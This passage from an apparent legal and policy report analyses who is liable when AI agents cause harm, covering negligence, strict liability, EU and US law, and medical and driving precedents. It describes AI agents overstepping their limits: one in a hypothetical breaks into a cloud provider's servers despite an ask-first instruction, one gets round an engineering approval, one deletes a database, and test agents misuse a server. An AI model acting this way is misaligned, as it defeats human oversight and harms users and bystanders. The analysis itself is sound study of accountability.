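Under the statute, defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. In the laboratory case, the university could argue that nobody there had reason to expect the agent to order the reagents and that the vendor should have built in a check, but it could not argue in its defense that the agent had placed the order by itself.

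### A class that opens at midnight

IMDA asked more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including academics, lawyers in private practice and employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI, how the law should handle such arguments. They worked through the question using a hypothetical case.

Alice uses a personal-assistant agent from Company Y. Y's terms make users responsible for what the agent does and include a warning that it may act unexpectedly. Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent access to that document. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

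Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes the documents of other people, some of whom become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classed the break-in as high-impact but noted that Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

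The group also heard about a real agent that got around an approval in much the same way. It had fixed a bug, but the head of engineering, who had to approve the change, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the fix.

### Negligence, element by element

Z and the identity-theft victims have no contract with Y, so they would probably sue for negligence. They would have to prove that each defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them a loss that was not too remote.

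Singapore law imposes a duty of care only if harm is foreseeable, the parties have a close enough relationship (proximity) and no policy reason weighs against a duty. The group generally agreed that harm was foreseeable but doubted proximity. Y has no dealings with the strangers whose documents Z stores, and a duty to all of them would amount to a duty to the whole world. But developers and providers intend their products for use at scale, and people expect them to patch security flaws. Some members also thought that a party with more control over how an agent runs is closer to its potential victims. The group suggested that Y's disclaimer might narrow its duty, but it would be odd if terms that only Alice accepted reduced what Y owed to Z.

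**Breach.** The group listed precautions that each party could reasonably have taken. It was less sure how much precaution the law should demand.

| Party | Possible precautions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclose its known failures | It can't anticipate every use |
| Tool provider | Block websites known to be harmful | Its browser tool worked as intended |
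| Company Y | Test for unsafe behaviour, build in human approval, and disclose remaining risks | Nobody has settled how much testing is enough |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and monitor it | Constant monitoring would be a heavy burden |
| Z | Keep up industry-standard security | It may or may not have to guard against agents in particular |

The group proposed judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". By that standard she did well, since she gave the instruction that the agent ignored, and few people would stay up to supervise an agent booking a class. Y is more exposed to liability because it could have made some approvals impossible for the agent to skip. This is fairly easy for purchases, which go through a payment page, but harder for a break-in, which may consist of many ordinary-looking commands.

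To establish causation, claimants who prove that Y skipped a safety test would also have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that Y would have fixed it. The agent's written reasoning would help Alice, because it suggests that the agent registered her instruction but disregarded it, and that a better-worded prompt would have made no difference. But the group warned that such reasoning does not always accurately record what led to an action.

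Some members thought a claimant would find it almost impossible to pinpoint what went wrong, since the cause might lie in the training data. Others replied that courts have dealt with difficult evidence before. The Hugging Face attack supports the first view, since even METR and Redwood's investigators relied on OpenAI for transcripts and free use of its models. A victim of identity theft would have neither, and even with a court order for the transcripts would still have to pay for the analysis.

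Under the remoteness rule, a defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, but the way the harm came about usually doesn't matter. IMDA cites the 1963 British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, in which workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. The defendant was liable because burns are a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children can reach them.

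The law therefore adopts one position in the philosophers' dispute about how specifically a person must foresee a harm. The outcome of a case is still open to argument because it depends on how broadly the court describes the type of harm. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial loss, even if it never imagined the agent would steal from other accounts. In Alice's case, financial loss from an agent that can use a credit card is foreseeable, but identity theft among strangers may not be. The group thought the break-in could be called an abnormal escalation from everyday errands.

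Some members argued that everyone now knows agents act in unexpected ways, so anyone who deploys one has foreseen even its unexpected actions. Taken literally, this argument would make every harm foreseeable, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

### When everyone took care

The group accepted that the break-in might have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z and the identity-theft victims would recover nothing under negligence law. This is the legal counterpart of the small responsibility gap that remains after the replies to Matthias. California's statute doesn't close it, because defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

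But the law can make someone pay without blaming them. IMDA leaves open who should pay, but suggests considering what each party disclosed and disclaimed, whether it was insured, how reasonable it was to rely on the agent, and whether those who benefit from the agent also bear its risks. If benefit matters most, Y and the model developer should bear the loss before the strangers whose documents leaked, because the strangers gained nothing from Alice's agent.

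### Paying without fault

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of carelessness. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the landowner was liable even though he had not been negligent. Some members of the group thought the case was a useful analogy for an agent that gets out of control, but others were reluctant to call agents "dangerous things", the category the rule covers.

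The group considered a version in which the model developer, system provider and deployer are all liable from the start. If Z lost $300,000, it could claim the full amount from Y, which could then seek contributions from the others. The companies would still have to argue about training data and safeguards, but Z would be paid before they resolved that dispute.

Members raised several objections:

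- An agent's harm can spread widely and unpredictably, and companies may stay out of a market if they face unlimited claims.
- Users who know that somebody else will pay may become careless.
- A developer that invested in safety would be as liable as one that didn't.

The last objection is weaker than it looks, because a careful developer should cause fewer accidents and so pay less, unless precautions do little to prevent them. Some members also replied that even a careful developer releases its product knowing that agents are unpredictable.

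As a compromise, a legislature could restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, or cap damages. It could also limit how far liability extends down a chain of events. A one-step limit might cover Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but not the people whose documents then leaked. IMDA recommends none of these options, and most of the group thought existing common law might handle many cases.

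### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is somebody who consents to act on behalf of another party, called the principal. Software can't consent, so it isn't an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

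Courts may still borrow from agency law to decide whether an AI agent's deals bind the company behind it. Mondaq sets out three doctrines. In the laboratory case, the agent has *actual authority* to buy reagents if the university's settings allow it to. It has *apparent authority* if the university's conduct gives a supplier good reason to think the order is authorised. Under *ratification*, the university may have to pay for an unauthorised order if it knowingly keeps and uses the reagents. Most American states also have a statute under which an "electronic agent" can form a binding contract that no human has reviewed.

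Contracts made by mistake are harder to handle. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case in which a glitch led two trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. A contract can be void if one side knew that the other had made a mistake, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes the trade. It looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program, found no knowledge of the mistake, and upheld the trades. One judge dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have seen the price as an obvious error. The majority's approach suits a program with fixed rules better than a language model, which may take an action its programmer never considered.

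Treating software as a tool stops companies from blaming it, but can also make it harder to hold them liable. If a university technician carelessly mixed the wrong reagents and hurt a visitor, the university would normally be liable as his employer, even if it had chosen and supervised him well. If an AI agent made the same mistake, the visitor might have to prove that the university itself was careless.

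A company that supplies AI can be its customer's agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. He had applied for jobs with Workday's customers, not with Workday, but American discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. A federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. Mondaq's account says at one point that Workday's tools could be the agent, but the company is the defendant that may have to pay. The ruling doesn't establish that Workday discriminated, but it suggests that a vendor can be directly liable when its software takes over a decision its customer used to make.

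### Europe's product rules

The European Union applies a form of strict liability to products. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers AI systems that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Since defects in complex products are hard to prove, the directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively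 difficult even after disclosure, a claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would help the injured cleaner, since she would not have to find the exact fault in the agent's training. They would probably help nobody in IMDA's hypothetical case. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Z could not. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data, but generally not purely financial losses such as those from identity theft. PocketOS could not have used it either, because it is a company and lost business data.

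A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries can remove this defence.

The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, not to organisations that deploy their products. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence by either easier to prove. If a claimant had shown that a defendant was at fault, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

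The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but doesn't give people a right to claim compensation. For systems it classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Alice would have none of these duties, because the Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers.

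The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that the EU AI Act's high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The delay also affects compensation, because a breach of the Act's safety requirements could let an injured person benefit from a presumption that the product was defective, but they cannot rely on such a breach until the duties apply.

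### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was breaking in.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to change this. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it covers both criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents. As MeriTalk summarises it, the bill would apply a different test to each party:

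- An operator is liable if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

The operator's test is puzzling in this form, because recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk, and the law doesn't recognise an agent as having a state of mind. In an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", which makes more sense. By that standard Alice probably wouldn't be liable. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was arguably reckless, but the bill wouldn't cover him, since a hostile blog post isn't hacking.

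The legal test for developers is close to negligence, because a developer can fail it without knowing what its agent could do. OpenAI could hardly have denied that it knew in July what its agent could do, since it was running a hacking test. It would have had to argue instead that its safeguards were reasonable despite the earlier warnings.

Murphy says that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison, which would be a severe penalty for something close to negligence. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a congressional event in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Executives already face civil claims. Florida's attorney general has sued Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI, though the suit mainly claims that the company's product is unsafe and its advertising misleading.

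The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. These majorities may help the bill, but they fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

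### Contracts that move the risk to customers

Legislators are trying to make developers liable, but developers are using contracts to pass the risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

AlphaFold 3's terms use the same two words to make a biochemist responsible for deciding whether to use a prediction, which is a decision she makes herself. In a contract for an agent, those words can make a company responsible for a decision that nobody there made.

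Contracts can also divide risk sensibly. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its agents' purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within that week. A large customer might also persuade the vendor to cover losses from unauthorised actions, though the vendor might require human approval in return. A consumer like Alice can only accept the terms or go without the agent. IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the last user will carry all the risk.

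These clauses don't bind the injured cleaner, and under the EU directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Singapore restricts some disclaimers by statute, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expects that broad ones may not be enforceable if challenged. A clause between a vendor and a university may still determine which of them bears the cost after the cleaner has been paid.

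A warning that agents "may act unexpectedly" is also of little use. A warning should give the reader something to act on, as a drug maker's warning should under the learned intermediary doctrine. Alice could act on a warning that the agent sometimes breaks into websites when it can't reach her.

### Dogs, reactors and ships

Proposals for reform differ mainly in whom they would make pay. Hawley would make the developer pay, and argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September that AI companies should be liable for harm from faulty products like any other manufacturer (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Developers have the most influence over how an agent behaves, and they can spread the cost of accidents across all their customers.

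Hawley's bills are more cautious than his speeches. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, liability depends on what a company knew and whether its safeguards were reasonable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes a test from that bill, "failure to exercise reasonable care", which is a fault standard. Reason objects that even this would make companies spend on safety the time and money they need to compete with other countries. A harder problem for strict developer liability is that the developer may not be the right target when a user orders the crime, or when many people have modified an open model.

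Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would start with the owner when assigning liability. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they base their proposal on medieval English animal law. They classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can |
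|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that advises businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners would be liable for Pomeranians and pit bulls, and regulators would keep wolves away from anything dangerous. These categories can be hard to apply. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were pit bulls by the group's own criteria, because OpenAI owned them and ran the test. Harvard Magazine presents the attack as a version of the wolf scenario because the agents surprised their creators. But if an agent became a wolf whenever it surprised its owner, owners could escape liability by supervising their agents badly.

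Under traditional common law, an owner who knows that his dog is dangerous is strictly liable if it bites someone, however carefully he kept it. A similar rule for agents would have applied to OpenAI from 27 June at the latest, when its staff learned that agents in a hacking test were misusing an internal server.

Compulsory insurance would make it more likely that victims get paid, whoever is liable. Keith reports that the October panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. The act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, but it caps their total liability. A similar scheme for AI could pay out even when nobody was at fault, but it might not fully compensate victims for losses above the cap. Insurers would also have to set premiums with little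 experience of how often agents cause serious damage. If they charged every company the same premium, careful companies would subsidise careless ones.

The most radical proposal would let courts sanction the AI itself. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent to a ship. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court seize the ship and sell it to pay a claim. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's money or shut down its software. Leibo and colleagues think courts could do this without settling whether an AI is conscious. Weinstock similarly suggests treating an agent somewhat like a corporation if nobody can trace it to a human.

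Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance so that there is money to seize. They base this on the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund.

Because of that limit, the main objection to legal personhood is that it would let people avoid responsibility for what their agents do. Suppose a company registers an agent with $50,000 of capital and takes $2 million in profit from it before the agent causes $5 million of damage. If the agent is the only defendant, the victims share $50,000 and the company keeps its profit. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use electronic legal persons in this way to shield themselves from liability.

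The comparison with ships also has a weakness, because an owner has good reason to come to court to defend a valuable ship that is hard to replace, but can copy an agent's software at almost no cost. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company may start another under a new name.

Their strongest case is an agent whose owner has died or can't be identified, since it has no known owner to shield. They doubt that requiring every agent to have a human or corporate owner would be enough, because owners can disappear. But an agent without a known owner may also have no capital, particularly if nobody registered it. Most of the laundering problem would disappear if courts could seize an agent's assets and still hold any owner they found liable for the rest.

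## Laboratories, medicine and driving: the same work advised and automated

Some industries have already settled who is responsible when software takes over work it used to advise on. The maker of an eye-screening program has accepted liability for the program's diagnoses, and a British law holds a company responsible for how its self-driving cars drive. Laboratories have mostly left responsibility with their scientists, even as software runs more of the experiments.

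### Experiments that run themselves

A chemist who consults a toxicity model is responsible for the experiment they choose. BLAZE, the research system in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), helps develop the idea, run the experiment and draft the paper. It stops for human approval at five points: the topic, the idea, the experiment, the submission, and ethics and authorship.

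Each approval leaves a record of who decided, when, why, and on which version of the work. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the approved file. Altering the file changes its hash, so an auditor can check exactly what the person approved.

Whoever approves a BLAZE experiment considers its computing cost, the sensitivity of its data and its use of resources. These criteria suit experiments that run on a computer, but they do not cover whether two reagents react, so a laboratory with a robotic bench needs another check.

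Le Cong of Stanford University co-founded LabOS, an AI system for physical laboratories. He told GEN, a biotechnology news site, that AI should carry out experiments while scientists frame the objectives, set the constraints, interpret the results and govern the risks. He recommends telling the AI that any action missing from the protocol needs human approval. This default is sensible because nobody has to think of every dangerous action in advance. But written rules didn't stop the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, so the ordering system and the robotic bench also have to block actions that nobody has approved.

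Cong compares scientists to passengers in a self-driving car, who set the destination and leave the driving to the machine. However, the company has already tested the car on the streets the passenger will travel, whereas a chemist who names a goal may be asking for an experiment that nobody has done.

### Whether tracing an action is enough

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay from the center's bioethics journal. The essay warns of a responsibility gap in science, where heavy reliance on agents may leave no human clearly accountable when errors or fabricated information cause harm, especially in medicine. It also warns that automating routine work could erode scientists' skills. That would widen the gap, since a scientist who has never run an assay by hand is less likely to notice when an agent has run one badly.

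*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents do not fundamentally change accountability in research. Scientists already work in large teams across several institutions. Institutions already answer for negligent staff, and manufacturers for defective products. Agents would work inside the same institutions, so most of the existing rules should carry over, as long as it is always clear which human or AI scientist took each action and why. If an experiment damaged a machine, investigators could check the records to see whether the experiment was badly designed or badly carried out. Tomašev and colleagues leave out research on human subjects, which they expect human experts to keep leading.

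These positions are less opposed than they look, because Tomašev and colleagues make their claim conditional on tracing. Tracing alone is not enough, though, because when a record ends with "the agent ordered the reagents", somebody must still decide which person answers for the agent. The comparison with staff is also weaker in law than in the laboratory, since a university may not automatically be liable for its software's mistakes as it is for its technicians'.

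Tomašev and colleagues, who all work for Google DeepMind, admit that agents give experts more work to review, and that it is unclear whether enough experts will be available to do this properly. Without enough experts, an institution could know exactly which agent did what and still have nobody who had understood the risk.

### A responsibility map

Ross King's team built Adam, which he describes as the first machine to make new discoveries by running its own physical experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) would assign responsibility according to each party's control, knowledge, ability to prevent the harm and formal duties. He thinks it too simple to blame whoever presses the final button. He wants institutions to answer seven questions in a "responsibility map" before they switch on an autonomous system. The right-hand column below is one possible set of answers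 for the laboratory with the robotic bench.

| The map names who | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| may authorise each class of experiment | The chemist for reagents already tested together, the safety officer for new combinations |
| monitors the experiment | A technician on the night shift |
| can suspend the system | The technician, and anyone in the room through an emergency stop |
| verifies the conclusions | A second chemist, who did not set the task |
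| investigates failures | The safety committee |
| reports incidents | The head of the laboratory |
| is legally and ethically accountable | The university, represented by the head of the laboratory |

With this map, somebody would have known before the accident that checking new combinations was their job. The map mainly addresses what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, the recognition of a duty to prevent harm. A university would need a contract to give the model's developer any duties.

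A map can also assign duties to people who are unable to carry them out. King warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process creates only an illusion of accountability. The approver needs enough information, time, authority and competence to step in. Physical evidence helps provide the information. King notes that a log entry recording that a robot dispensed 100 microlitres is weaker evidence than a balance reading.

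### Who vouches for 722 manuscripts?

Who checks the conclusions became a pressing question in mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

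A Lean proof removes most doubt about the reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. For example, if a definition accidentally describes something that cannot exist, every statement about all such things is true, and Lean will accept a worthless proof.

*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) offers a useful test for the other manuscripts. It defines *R*(*g*) as the set of identifiable human researchers who take responsibility for presenting a claim *g* as warranted. A lead researcher may replace all her human assistants with language models, but the set must still include at least one person.

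An earlier OpenAI result passes the test. In 2026 a model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. King reports that outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, checked and simplified the proof, so named experts vouch for it. For a manuscript that has neither a Lean proof nor a human reviewer, *R*(*g*) may be empty. OpenAI is accountable for publishing the manuscript and describing it honestly, but warning readers about errors does not commit OpenAI to the theorem being true.

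Like a biochemist using an AlphaFold prediction, a mathematician who builds on such a manuscript can check it, and she answers for the result if she doesn't. But if each manuscript took one specialist a week, checking all 722 would take that specialist almost 14 years.

To fund the checking of scientific findings, Tomašev and colleagues suggest withholding part of the income from an AI scientist's discovery until an independent laboratory has reproduced it. That laboratory would earn a bounty. A similar bounty could attract reviewers to proofs, though few theorems earn any income to withhold.

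### Sign-off in a medicine factory

Drug makers have less freedom to publish first and check later. In October 2025, FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs. The company told them it had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. When the inspectors pointed out that it had never validated its manufacturing process, the company replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

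In its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2 April 2026), the FDA treated the failure to review these documents as a violation in its own right. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit, which oversees production and product quality, must review and clear any output from an AI agent. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reports that the FDA had never before cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI.

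The FDA calls the software in this case an agent, but it only advised, because it wrote documents that people then used. The company's excuse resembles that of John, who threw away the treadmill's booklet without reading it. A drug maker has a duty to know the rules, even if its software leaves them out. In the letter, the FDA also tells the company that it is responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of its agreements with contractors. The AI was far from the only problem. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

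The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how much review is enough. The FDA's letter doesn't specify, so a quality manager could nominally comply by signing a hundred documents in an hour.

EU inspectors wrote the European Union's draft rules, *Annex 22*, with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The draft covers AI in manufacturing tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical tasks, it accepts only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. This excludes language models, and therefore most current agents. Companies may use language models for less critical tasks, but qualified staff are always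 responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

A model that the draft allows must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process worked. The company may test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision. If it does, it must write down the operator's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual job. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output.

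A company therefore can't substitute a human operator for testing without monitoring how well the operator does the job. For instance, it might insert known errors into the operator's work and see how many he catches. This offers some protection against a moral crumple zone, because if the reviewing task were impossible to do well, the operator's results would show it before a patient was hurt.

The exclusion of language models may be dropped. The European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice*, published for a workshop in June and July 2026, reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing them. The agency asked experts whether there are critical decisions that guardrails and human oversight cannot make safe. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described the annex as a draft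 on 17 November.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. When software only marks suspicious spots on a photograph of the retina, an eye specialist reads the image and is responsible for the diagnosis.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, a program that makes the diagnosis itself. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The program then either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in 12 months, and no doctor has to read the photographs. The authorisation covered one disease, in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with it, and one model of camera. If the photographs are too poor to use, the program gives no result.

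In the trial behind the authorisation, which analysed 819 patients from ten primary care sites, the program detected 87.2% of those who needed a referral because they had more than mild disease, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the program's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has a similar policy, under which developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure themselves against it. The clinic is presumably still responsible for its own mistakes, such as using the wrong camera or losing the referral.

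This allocation fits the two conditions for blame. Nobody at the clinic can read a retina well enough to catch a wrong result, so blaming the staff for trusting the program would be unfair. The maker doesn't know which patients will get a wrong result, but it knows roughly how many will, and it can improve the program or stop selling it.

A known error rate also lets an insurer set a price. Suppose one screening in 10,000 leads to a successful claim, and the average claim costs $500,000. The expected cost is then $50 per screening, which the maker can add to its fee.

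Iong discusses a different solution, in which the hospital is liable for an autonomous system much as it is for an employee. Some legal theorists go further and hold that a hospital can never delegate to a machine its duty to provide safe care. This would give hospitals a strong reason to vet the systems they buy, but it could also deter them from buying useful ones. Hospitals would be less deterred if the maker accepted liability, and a patient may be better off if both are liable.

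### Prescription renewals in Utah

Software can remind a doctor that a patient's blood-pressure pills are running out, and the doctor decides whether to renew them. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic makes that decision and issues the renewal. Utah has an office that can temporarily relax state rules for AI trials.

The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The system can renew only prescriptions that a human clinician has already written. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system may handle that class alone. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers the system.

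The evidence at the start of the pilot was weaker than for the eye test. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This self-reported figure measures agreement on new complaints, whereas a dangerous renewal is more likely to involve something that has changed since the original prescription, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys.

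Reviewing 250 renewals gives some protection, but it could easily miss a rare error. If doctors find no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the highest error rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>250</sup> = 0.05

which gives a *p* of about 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. The real rate may be far lower, but 250 clean cases can't prove it.

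The insurance gives an injured patient a solvent party to claim from, but a court may not find that party at fault. Doctronic might argue that the original doctor chose the wrong drug. That doctor could reply that the drug was right a year ago and that she had no part in the renewal.

### From driver assistance to self-driving

Driving has gone through a similar change in stages. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver therefore remains responsible in much the same way as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, but may have only a second or two to overrule the system.

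In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. He was also pressing the accelerator. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee alone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for and had led drivers to expect too much of it.

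In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury put only part of the blame on the driver, who had a duty to supervise and had stopped looking at the road. Dividing the fault took six years and a trial, and another jury could divide it differently in the next crash.

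Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to establish, before any crash, who is accountable for how a self-driving car drives. A car can qualify as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The company that puts the car forward for authorisation, called the "authorised self-driving entity", has to show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent. It then answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The government can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime.

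The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but she is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. She must also take over if the car signals her to with enough notice, and she loses her protection from prosecution if she ignores the signal. If nobody in the car has this role, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties.

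Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer, so the injured person doesn't have to wait for an investigation of the software.

Autopilot as McGee used it would not qualify, because he had to keep watching. He would have remained the driver in law, and his foot on the accelerator would have weakened any claim that the car was driving itself. But the Act also restricts marketing that could make people think driver assistance is self-driving, which addresses part of the complaint against Tesla. The government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, so no serious crash has yet tested how it divides responsibility.

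### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Digital Diagnostics, Doctronic and Britain's authorised companies can each take on responsibility that used to belong to a doctor or driver because they meet four conditions that a general-purpose agent meets poorly.

| Condition | Eye screening | Utah renewals | British self-driving cars | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | One disease, two possible results | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Driving, in the places and conditions authorised | Whatever the user asks and the tools allow |
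| One company behind the whole system | The maker | Doctronic | The authorised company | Usually several, each controlling a part |
| Measured error rate | Yes, from a trial | Partly, from reviewed renewals | The company must show that the car is safe enough | For some test tasks, rarely for the task at hand |
| Insurance | Malpractice cover | Malpractice cover | Compulsory motor insurance | Usually optional |

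The bounded task matters most, because the error rate and the insurance depend on it. GEN cites a figure from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that autonomous vehicles crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an agent that books classes and orders reagents, because its tasks have no common unit like the mile. An insurer can still insure the agent, but it has to guess the price or set a low limit.

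Whether one company answers for the whole system is partly a matter of choice. A British authorised company doesn't have to make every component of its cars, but it has to vouch for how they drive. The vendor of an agent could also vouch for its product, even if it bought the language model from another company. At least one large AI provider has instead passed the risk to its business customers.

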